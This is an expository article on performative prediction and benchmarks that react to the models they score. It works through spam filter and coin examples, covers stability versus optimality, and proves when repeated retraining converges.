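# Performative prediction as a model of benchmarks that react to the models they score

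## What does it mean for a benchmark to react to the models it scores?

Performative prediction is the theory of predictions that change the data they are later scored on. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it until it is no longer clear. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) gave such effects a mathematical form that machine learning could use. Some tests of AI systems, called reacting benchmarks here, seem to have the same structure, because their questions, attackers or answer keys change in response to the systems already tested. Their scores are hard to interpret, since a model's score can rise or fall without any change to the model.

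### Benchmarks, loss and risk

A benchmark is usually a set of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring responses. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the standard procedure: split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

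A mail provider choosing between two crude spam filters follows the same procedure on a small scale. The word filter blocks every message that contains "prize", and the link filter blocks every message with more than three links. In this invented example, 50 of every 100 incoming messages are spam. The word filter blocks 40 of the spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, while the link filter blocks 30 of the spam messages and 4 of the legitimate ones.

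Loss is the penalty for a single prediction, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. Risk is the average loss over all the mail that a filter could meet, and the test distribution is the mix of messages, with their true labels, over which one takes that average. The word filter misses 10 spam messages and blocks 2 honest ones, so its risk is 12%. The link filter misses 20 and wrongly blocks 4, which makes 24%. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the filter, $z$ for a message together with its correct label, $\ell$ for the loss and $D$ for the test distribution,

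$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A test set is a finite sample from $D$, and the score on it estimates the risk. The standard theory assumes that $D$ stays the same whichever filter the provider picks, and that the training examples are drawn independently from $D$. Deployment can break the first assumption, and *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) points out that it can also break the second. A learner who has seen only last month's mail has no sample of the mail that people will send in response to the new filter.

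### Three ways the test can move

A benchmark reacts most deliberately through the people who write its test items. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage follows from another. Hired annotators wrote examples that fooled the current model but that another person would get right. *Dynabench* (2021) turned this into a standing platform, where each round of data collection starts from the best model of the day. In both, what annotators submit depends on the model they face. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that a large number of such items will probably shift the data distribution, perhaps by giving rare events too much weight.

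In security, an opponent supplies the items. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues describe malicious actors who adapt to evade a detector, forcing its owner to keep retraining it. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) classes adversarial learning as performative by nature, because attackers and detectors update in response to each other. For example, spammers stop writing "prize" once the word filter is running. A test of a chatbot's safeguards works the same way if the testers may study the safeguard and revise their prompts until one gets through, since a different safeguard would lead them to different prompts.

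A benchmark can also react to models without anyone intending it to. Some machine-translation benchmarks take their sentences from Wikipedia, which people can use language models to write. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) simulated the effect by replacing a benchmark's non-English reference sentences with translations by a GPT model, then scoring several translation systems against the new references. In most cases the scores went up, and the order of the systems could reverse, even though the systems themselves had not changed. Since the researchers made the altered references themselves, the experiment shows how model-written text can affect scores, but not how much of it live benchmarks already contain.

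Model outputs can also influence the rivals and judges used in a benchmark. If a benchmark ranks models against each other, new entrants trained on one model's answers change the field that model competes in. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, even adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models, and language models used as judges favour their own output, so replacing the judge with a newer model changes the test.

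### Reaction, drift and overfitting

Tests also change for reasons unrelated to the models they score. In December, shops put the word "prize" in honest newsletters, whichever spam filter the email provider runs. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. An ageing population changes the patients a model assesses, whether or not the model is used, whereas a triage system can itself change who turns up and when. The literature calls the first kind of change exogenous shift and the second endogenous shift.

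The mail reacted to the filter only if it would have changed differently had the provider run the other filter. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model, deployed at two different times, brings about the same distribution, so their framework cannot represent mail that changes because it is December. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the response to a model vary with the date.

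A provider could measure the two effects separately. To measure the drift, it could compare the mail on two dates under the same filter. To measure the reaction, it could compare two filters on the same date, using two groups of users whom the spammers can tell apart. Comparing last year's filter on last year's mail with this year's filter on this year's mail doesn't separate the effects, because both the filter and the date have changed. Successive rounds of a benchmark often allow only this last comparison.

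A benchmark can change without reacting to the models it scores. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) lists several kinds of dynamic data collection, including adversarial annotation and leaderboards that renew their test set at intervals. If the test set is renewed only because the schedule calls for it, the change is drift. It becomes a reaction if the people writing the new items look at what the models got right last time.

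Overfitting differs from a reaction because the test itself has not changed. In statistical theory, evaluators should keep the test set locked away. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where popular ones draw millions of downloads and evaluations. If the provider tries 500 variants of its filter on an archive of 1,000 old messages and picks the winner, the winner's score on the archive overstates its performance, even if spammers have changed nothing. A fresh sample of the same kind of mail would expose the problem. If spammers had reacted to the filter, a fresh sample of the old kind of mail would not help, because that kind of mail would have stopped arriving.

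Fixed tests have held up rather well against overfitting. The same essay reports that the rankings of image-recognition models on ImageNet, for years the field's central benchmark, carried over to many other datasets, although the absolute accuracies did not. But this is not evidence about tests that change in response to particular models. The ranking on such a test can depend on which model changed it, as the spam filter example will show.

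Reaction also overlaps with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, warn against equating the two. When drivers crowd a recommended road, the prediction behind the recommendation fails even though they aren't gaming anything.

### The distribution map and the two risks

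To describe a reaction, we need to know how the mail that arrives depends on the filter that is running. Perdomo and colleagues call this relationship the distribution map and write it $D(\theta)$. It covers whatever happens between deployment and the next batch of data, without assuming a mechanism. The person choosing the filter generally does not know the map and learns one point of it at a time, by deploying a filter and seeing what mail arrives.

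Suppose that the word filter goes live and the spammers respond, so that only 10 of their 50 messages still contain "prize"; their links stay as they were. Suppose that under the link filter they would instead cut down on links, leaving 15 of the 50 messages with more than three, and would keep the word. Honest mail does not change. The error rates are then:

| Mail that arrives under | Word filter | Link filter |
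|---|---|---|
| no filter | 12% | 24% |
| the word filter | 42% | 24% |
| the link filter | 12% | 39% |

Performative risk is the expected loss of a filter on the mail that it brings about itself: 42% for the word filter and 39% for the link filter. Decoupled risk is the expected loss of one filter on the mail that some filter, possibly another one, has brought about, so it covers all four cells in the lower two rows. Its symbol has two arguments, of which the first sets the data and the second is the filter under test:

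$$\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\varphi)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta).$$

The link filter's score on mail shaped by the word filter is thus DPR(word, link), or 24%.

The word filter makes half as many mistakes as the link filter on the original mail, nearly twice as many on mail shaped by the word filter, and far fewer on mail shaped by the link filter. Each filter therefore does worse than the other on the mail it shaped. A filter is performatively stable if it is the best choice on the mail it shaped, so neither filter is stable. The performatively optimal filter is the one with the lowest performative risk, which of these two is the link filter.

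The two risks also correspond to two moments in the life of a model, as ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* explains. A provider that has been running the word filter, and now tests the link filter on current mail, sees an error rate of 24%. It makes the switch, the spammers respond, and some weeks later the rate is 39%. Both measurements were correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the final figure accordingly:

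$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta) + \big[\mathrm{PR}(\theta) - \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)\big],$$

which here reads 39 = 24 + 15. They call it learning when a model does well on the data already in place, so that the first term is small. Steering means moving the data to where the loss is lower, which makes the bracket negative. The provider in the example learned, and then the spammers' response took back 15 points.

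### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A prediction is self-negating if the response to it makes it less accurate, and self-fulfilling if the response makes it come true. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. A model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. Another model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

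The spammers' response to the word filter is self-negating. The effect would be self-fulfilling if the provider labeled messages by what its users did, counting as spam everything they left in the spam folder. Hardly anyone checks that folder, so the 2 honest messages that the filter wrongly blocked would be recorded as spam. The filter's recorded error rate would drop from 42% to 40%, although the filter had not improved.

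Benchmarks that react to the models they score divide in roughly the same way. Annotators and attackers look for inputs a model gets wrong, which lowers its score below what it would earn on inputs chosen without regard to it. Reference answers that incorporate a model's outputs raise its score, because the model's habits, including its mistakes, become the standard for marking. The same unchanged model can therefore score low on an adversarial test and high on one whose reference answers include its outputs.

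### From economic forecasts to machine learning

Economists were the first to encounter this problem. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause activity that changed the predicted outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

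In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, asked whether a public forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it. Let $\hat{y}$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the vote that a pollster announces for a party, and let $R(\hat{y})$ be the share that the party then wins. The forecast comes true if $R(\hat{y})=\hat{y}$. The difference $R(\hat{y})-\hat{y}$ cannot be negative at $\hat{y}=0$, because a vote share cannot be below 0, and it cannot be positive at $\hat{y}=1$, because a vote share cannot be above 1. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some $\hat{y}$ from 0 to 1, and a pollster who announces that share will be right. For example, with an underdog effect of $R(\hat{y})=0.6-0.2\hat{y}$, a forecast of 50% comes true. The proof depends on $R$ being continuous, and it shows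 that a correct forecast exists but doesn't help the pollster estimate $R$.

Economic theorists took up the idea, and sociologists such as Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie, both cited in the slides of UAI's *Performative prediction* (2024), studied performativity in markets. (The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, such as "I promise".) Researchers in statistics and machine learning continued to treat the data source as unaffected by the model until the 2020 paper. Adapting the idea to machine learning took more than translation, because Simon's pollster announces a single number, while a filter makes a separate decision about every message, and both the messages and their labels may change in response. The available filters may also all be poor, so a filter can be consistent with the mail sent in response to it without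 being the best the provider could do.

Perdomo and colleagues had in mind deployed predictors, such as those used for loans, traffic, policing and recommendations, where people act on what the model predicts. Hardly anyone acts on a model's answer to an exam question. The annotator acts on the discovery that the answer was wrong, the attacker acts on the discovery that a prompt got through, and the Wikipedia editor may just paste the text. For the theory to carry over, a given model would always have to lead to the same distribution of test items. This is already a simplification for spam filters, since spammers remember old filters. It is a hypothesis for benchmarks, and could hold for some evaluations and fail for others.

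## What are performative stability and optimality, and why do they differ?

Of the two spam filters, the link filter had the lower performative risk, 39% against 42%, but the word filter made fewer mistakes on the mail that resulted from deploying the link filter. "Best" can therefore mean either having the lowest performative risk or making the fewest mistakes on the mail that results from deploying a given filter. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two meanings with decoupled risk, DPR(φ, θ), the expected loss of model θ on the data that results from deploying model φ.

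In symbols, a performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ and a performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta_{PS}) \le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta) \quad\text{for every } \theta,$$
$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PO},\theta_{PO}) \le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta) \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

Each row of the spam filters' error table covers the mail that arrives under one filter. That filter is stable if no other filter has a lower error in the same row. It is optimal if no other filter has a lower error on its own mail, which is a comparison along the table's diagonal. If the mail did not change with the filter, all rows would be identical and both tests would pick out the ordinary best fit.

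Stability and optimality also coincide for the pollster of 1954, because a forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast can beat it. They can differ in machine learning, which, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, does not assume that perfect prediction is possible.

### A coin that moves towards the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the gap with a coin. A forecaster sees a signal $X$, either +1 or −1, and states the probability of heads ($Y=1$) as $\tfrac12+\theta X$. With θ = 0.2, for example, the forecast is 70% after a positive signal and 30% after a negative one. The true probability of heads is

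$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here μ is how much the signal reveals about the coin when the forecaster always says 50%, and ε is how strongly the coin follows the forecast. Unlike real coins, people may respond to forecasts in this way. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) mentions a student who hears that a model predicts a poor exam result, stops studying and then does poorly.

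The loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast. Suppose that model φ is running and we score model θ on the resulting tosses. Expanding the square gives

$$\big(Y-\tfrac12-\theta X\big)^2=\big(Y-\tfrac12\big)^2-2\theta X\big(Y-\tfrac12\big)+\theta^2X^2.$$

The first term is always 1/4, because $Y-\tfrac12$ is either +1/2 or −1/2, and $X^2$ is always 1. The average of $X(Y-\tfrac12)$ is μ + εφ, the coin's bias while φ is running. Hence

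$$\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)=\tfrac14-2\theta(\mu+\varepsilon\varphi)+\theta^2,$$

and putting θ in both places gives the performative risk

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2.$$

Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A forecaster who ignores the reaction picks θ = μ = 0.20. The best model for the data that φ produces is μ + εφ. A stable model therefore satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal model minimises the quadratic, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

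| Model | Forecast after X = +1 | Heads after X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, θ = 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 75% happen 75% of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by nearly 7 points and still has the lower loss. To see why, write $p$ for the true probability of heads and split the expected loss into the noise in the coin and the error in the forecast:

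$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=p(1-p)+(\text{forecast}-p)^2.$$

The stable model's expected loss is 0.1875 from noise plus 0 from forecast error, and the optimal model's is 0.1789 plus 0.0044. The exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from 50:50, which makes it easier to predict, and this reduces the noise term by about twice as much as the exaggeration adds in forecast error. Someone who used the 83% forecast to place bets would be worse informed than someone who used the stable model's forecast.

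A leaderboard that scored the stable and optimal models on the same tosses would rank the performative optimum lower, whichever of the three models' data it used. Lower scores are better, and the stable model scores 0.1792 against the optimal model's 0.1833 on the optimal model's own data, 0.1875 against 0.1944 on the stable model's data, and 0.1925 against 0.2011 on the ordinary model's data.

### What one deployment can reveal

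Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple empirical check for stability. One deploys the model, collects the data that follow, fits the best model to them, and sees whether it improves on the deployed one. Kehrenberg and colleagues accordingly call stability a property of a single model, whereas certifying an optimum requires considering every other model on the data that it would bring about.

More data from the same deployment will not reveal which θ is optimal. Suppose a forecaster uses θ = 0.25 for years and finds that heads follows a positive signal 75% of the time. The coin may react to the forecasts, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, or it may be an ordinary coin with μ = 0.25 and ε = 0. Both coins produce the same distribution of data at θ = 0.25, but the optimal θ is 0.333 for the coin that reacts and 0.25 for the ordinary one.

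A second deployment, with θ = 0, would show which coin the forecaster faces, because heads would follow a positive signal 75% of the time with the ordinary coin and 70% with the reacting one. Two deployments are enough only because the forecaster knows that the reaction is linear in θ. Without some knowledge of this kind, the forecaster could rule out almost nothing about what an untried model would bring about.

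The stability check can also fail to rule out any model. Miller and colleagues describe a setting in which the outcome is random with an average of θx, where x is a positive feature and θ is the parameter the forecaster has deployed. Every model is then the best fit for the data it produces, so every model passes. But the risk grows with the square of θ, because larger outcomes are also noisier, so only θ = 0 is optimal. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to members of an echo chamber, who hear nothing that contradicts them.

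### Learning and steering

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the example of a video platform that wants to predict what its viewers will watch. The platform can fit its data better, or it can reward creators for making more uniform videos, whose audiences are easier to predict. The paper separates these two routes by splitting the performative risk, as in the spam example, into the new model's loss on data collected under an earlier model and the change in that loss on data collected after the new model is deployed.

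If the optimal coin model replaces the stable one, the split is 0.1833 = 0.1944 − 0.0111, where 0.1944 is the optimal model's score on the data collected under the stable model. The stable model scores 0.1875 on that data, so the optimal model fits it worse by 0.0069 but gains 0.0111 by steering. If the earlier model had instead forecast 50% every time (φ = 0), the split would have been 0.1833 = 0.2278 − 0.0444. It therefore makes little sense to say how much a model steers without naming the model it replaced.

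Hardt and colleagues call fitting a model to existing data ex-ante optimisation, and minimising the performative risk itself ex-post optimisation. How much a firm can gain by switching from the first to the second depends on its performative power, $P$, which is the largest average change in people's data that any action open to the firm could cause. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most $4LP$ above the optimum. A firm with hardly any influence on its data therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring steering.

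### How far apart can the two be?

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|_2\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. On the right, ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. Earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. $L$ is again the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the model's parameters, so a model at distance $d$ from the best fit has a loss at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$ higher than the best fit's. The bound holds only if ε and $L$ are finite and γ is greater than zero.

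To prove the bound, let $d$ be the distance between the stable and the optimal model. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. Moving from that data to the data the optimal model itself induces can lower its loss by at most $L\varepsilon d$. When each model is scored on the data it induces, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's, so $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2\le L\varepsilon d$. Dividing by $d$ gives $d\le \tfrac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$.

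For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, $L$ and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. A bound this loose is still useful, but Miller and colleagues construct a case in which it excludes no model. Let the data be a single number, $z=\varepsilon\theta$, and let the loss be $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$, with θ between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.75. (They use general constants. The losses here can be negative, but adding a constant would fix that.) Only θ = 0 is stable, since it makes $z$ zero and the best fit to zero is zero. The performative risk is $-\tfrac14\theta^2$, so the only stable model is the worst one in the range, and the optima are at −1 and 1. The bound is 1.5, but no model in the range is more than 1 away from zero.

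### When is the performative risk convex?

A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Concave functions bend the other way, and their lowest points lie at the edges of the range. In the example with the worst stable model, the loss is convex in θ for any fixed data, but the performative risk is concave.

This can happen because the parameter enters the performative risk twice. For the coin, DPR(φ, θ) is an upward-curving parabola in θ and a straight line in φ, so it is convex in each parameter separately. But it contains the product −2εφθ, which becomes −2εθ² when the two parameters are the same. Once ε exceeds 1/2, this term outweighs the +θ² from the loss, and the performative risk curves downwards. Perdomo and colleagues use this coin, with μ adjusted to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, to prove that a well-behaved loss does not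 guarantee a convex performative risk.

Miller and colleagues worked out when convexity does survive. Besides ε and γ, their condition uses β, the most that the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point moves by one unit. They also assume what they call mixture dominance: for any two models and any fixed model that one scores, the data brought about by an average of the two must give a loss no higher than a mixture of the data that each brings about. Under these assumptions the curvature of the performative risk is at least

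$$\gamma-2\varepsilon\beta,$$

so the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β). The coin satisfies mixture dominance and has β = γ = 2. The formula gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is exactly the curvature of its performative risk. In general the threshold cannot be raised, because just above it the example with the worst stable model turns concave. It is half the sensitivity below which repeated retraining is sure to converge, so there are settings in which retraining settles reliably on the worst model.

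Some reactions keep the performative risk convex however strong they are. In a model of election forecasting by the same researchers, the forecaster's parameters shift the average winning margin along a straight line, and with squared loss the performative risk is always convex. Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but doesn't bring the stable model closer to it. Suppose that an outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, with a standard deviation equal to the forecast, and that the loss is half the squared error. The performative risk is again convex, but the stable forecast is 10, with a risk of 50, while the optimal forecast is 5, with a risk of 25, because halving the forecast also halves the outcome's standard deviation.

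### How to look for an optimum

Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss downhill. The slope of the performative risk has a second part, which depends on how the data would change with the model, and the data from one deployment do not contain it. Derivative-free methods instead deploy a slightly altered model, measure whether the loss went up or down, and adjust the model accordingly. Even when the risk is convex, these methods need about $d^2/\Delta^2$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, to get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk for a model with $d$ parameters.

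Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that models the reaction first. It deploys randomly chosen models, estimates from the results how the data shift with the parameters, and then minimises the predicted performative risk without further deployments. If the data shift linearly with the parameters, and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, about $d/\Delta$ samples are enough. For 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is on the order of a thousand samples instead of a million.

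In their simulation of a bank whose loan applicants adjust their applications to its model, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples when the reaction was weak, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Both reached clearly higher accuracy than methods for finding stable models. But the simulated applicants' data shift linearly with the model's parameters, exactly as the two-stage method assumes. If the method's model of the reaction were wrong, some error would remain no matter how much data the bank collected.

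A third approach, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe in their survey, comes from the study of bandits, problems in which one learns an option's reward only by trying it. Here, each deployment reveals the new data as well as the deployed model's loss, so one can score every other model on those data. If ε and $L$ are known, these scores can rule out some models without deploying them. Suppose that the coin forecaster has deployed only θ = 0.25, at a risk of 0.1875. On the resulting data, a model that lies a distance $d$ away scores $0.1875+d^2$, and its risk on its own data could be lower than this by at most $0.4d$. Any model more than 0.4 away must therefore be worse than θ = 0.25, which rules out everything above 0.65.

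Such reasoning requires a reliable value for ε, and there is little empirical evidence for choosing one. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the data that followed each one. Experiments in this field assume how the data will react to a model.

### A developer whose model provokes its own test

Suppose annotators study the answers of a developer's model and then write a new set of test items. If the model is stable, no other model the developer could have built would do better on those items, and training on them would return the same model. The developer can check this from a single round if it has enough items. A model that passes this check could still be bad, and a different model might have led the annotators to write an easier test and scored higher on it.

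A model is optimal if none of the developer's other models would get a lower loss when each is scored on the test that annotators write in response to it. Its low loss may come partly from an easier test. For instance, a model that gives short answers might show annotators fewer weaknesses to target, which might make their items easier. To find out which model is optimal, the developer would have to send several models to the annotators and pay for a round of items for each, or have a good theory of how annotators react. Even then, the optimal model could do worse than its rivals on every set of items given to all of them, much as the optimal coin model does worse than the stable one.

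Whether a developer aims for stability or optimality may depend on how many others share the benchmark. Hardt and colleagues analyse a market in which firms have the same loss function and each person picks a firm at random. As the number of firms grows, each has less influence on the data, and the equilibrium in which all deploy the same model approaches a stable point. A monopolist, or a group of firms acting together, would choose the optimum. If benchmarks work similarly, a developer has the most to gain from steering the benchmark when its model is the annotators' only target, and has little reason to do more than fit the existing items when its model is one of fifty feeding the same pool.

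## When does repeated retraining settle down?

A mail provider that always switches to the filter with fewer mistakes on current mail will keep switching forever, because each of its two filters does worse than the other on the mail that arrives while it is in use. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, retraining does settle down. The best fit to the tosses that follow forecast θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ, so a forecaster who starts at 0 and keeps adopting the best fit moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value of 0.25.

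Both are doing repeated retraining: deploy a model, collect the data it brings about, fit the best model to those data, deploy that one, and so on. If $G(\theta)$ stands for the best fit to the data that θ brings about, the procedure is

$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A fixed point of $G$ is a model that $G$ returns unchanged. When each dataset has a single best fit, the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable models, so retraining settles down if repeatedly applying $G$ converges.

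### A forecast that shifts an average

Suppose a forecaster announces a number θ, and the outcome then averages 1 + bθ, with noise that does not depend on the forecast. Under squared loss, the best fit to any dataset is its average, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + bθ. The outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast if b is positive and in the opposite direction if b is negative.

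| Round | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | −0.488 |
| Stable forecast | 2 | 0.667 | 0.455 |

The stable forecast solves θ = 1 + bθ, so it equals 1/(1 − b). Subtracting this value from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the forecast's difference from it by b. With b = 0.5, the forecasts climb towards 2. With b = −0.5, they alternate above and below 0.667, getting closer each round. With b = −1.2, a stable forecast still exists, but the forecasts alternate around it and move further away each round unless they start there.

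*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example with a negative reaction. Suppose rain would add 10 minutes to a trip if drivers ignored the forecast, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough of them away to shorten the actual delay by half a minute. If the model predicts a 10-minute delay, the actual delay is 5 minutes. When the model is retrained to predict 5, the delay rises to 7.5, and with further retraining the predictions settle at about 6.67.

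### Sensitivity, smoothness and convexity

To extend this to models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues use three constants, ε, β and γ, all of which appeared in the comparison of stable and optimal models. With $W_1$ for earth mover's distance, the sensitivity ε satisfies

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'.$$

In the forecasting example, changing θ by one unit shifts every outcome by $b$, so ε is the absolute value of $b$.

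Joint smoothness applies the limit β on the slope of the loss to changes in the model as well as to changes in the data. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's parameters,

$$\|\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\|_2\le\beta\|z-z'\|_2,\qquad \|\nabla\ell(z;\theta)-\nabla\ell(z;\theta')\|_2\le\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|_2.$$

The first inequality keeps a small change in the data from greatly altering which way the model should move. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof of the convergence theorem that needs only this one.

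Strong convexity means that the minimum curvature γ is greater than zero. In symbols,

$$\ell(z;\theta')\ge\ell(z;\theta)+\nabla\ell(z;\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|_2^2.$$

For the squared loss $(z-\theta)^2$, β and γ are both 2, as they were for the coin.

The theorem depends on the three constants only through the ratio εβ/γ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing units cannot lower this ratio. Doubling the scale of the parameters halves both ε and β, the smoothness in the data, and divides γ by four, so the ratio stays the same.

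### The convergence theorem and its proof

If εβ/γ is below 1, Perdomo and colleagues prove, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point:

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|_2\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|_2.$$

This kind of convergence, where each round multiplies the distance by at most a fixed factor, is called linear. Its speed depends on the factor. To guarantee a 99% reduction in the initial distance, retraining needs 7 rounds if the factor is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

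The proof compares two deployed models, φ and θ, with the models that retraining produces from each, G(φ) and G(θ). Let $g_\theta(\psi)$ be the average slope of the loss at a model ψ over the data that results from deploying θ.

Strong convexity comes in first. On θ's data the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at G(θ), where the slope is zero. Away from that point the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, so at G(φ) it satisfies

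$$\|g_\theta(G(\varphi))\|_2\ge\gamma\,\|G(\varphi)-G(\theta)\|_2.$$

The second step looks at the same slope from the side of the shifted data. On φ's data the slope at G(φ) would be zero, since G(φ) is the best fit there. Going from φ's data to θ's moves the data points by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ on average, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. Hence

$$\|g_\theta(G(\varphi))\|_2\le\varepsilon\beta\,\|\theta-\varphi\|_2.$$

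Together, the two inequalities give

$$\|G(\varphi)-G(\theta)\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\varphi-\theta\|_2.$$

If the factor is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, which makes $G$ a contraction. (A best fit at the edge of the allowed range can have a slope other than zero. The original proof works with inequalities that cover this case.)

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a unique fixed point. Let $q$ be the contraction factor. Each change of model is at most $q$ times as large as the one before, so the changes add up to at most $\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|/(1-q)$ and the sequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because $G$ is continuous. There cannot be two fixed points, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Setting φ = θ_PS in the contraction inequality and applying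 it once per round gives the rate of convergence.

The same argument also bounds a retrained model's distance from the stable one. If the latest round changed the model by $s$, the model was at most $s/(1-q)$ from the stable one before that round. When $q$ is close to 1, a small change is therefore weak evidence that the model is near the stable one. With $b = 0.99$, a forecast of 99 moves only to 99.01 in the next round, although the stable forecast is 100.

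### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weak the reaction is. Let the outcome be $y=\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss $\beta y\theta$, with θ between −1 and 1. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range, −1 if $y$ is positive and 1 if it is negative. The only stable forecast is 0, but a forecaster who starts at 0.01 jumps to −1, then to 1, then back to −1, even if ε is one in a million.

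Penalising large parameters can stop the swings. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss moves the best fit to $-\tfrac{\varepsilon\beta}{\lambda}\theta$, as long as that lies within the range, and the swings die out once $\lambda$ exceeds $\varepsilon\beta$. But the penalty also changes the objective being minimised.

The smoothness condition rules out losses with corners. In the counterexample, the outcome is again $y=\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $C\max(-1,y\theta)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which has a corner where $y\theta=-1$. If $C$ is large enough, the best fit is at the corner, and a small change in the data can move the corner a long way. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a model that starts at $\theta=2$ moves to $-5$ when retrained, then back to $2$, and keeps alternating between the two values.

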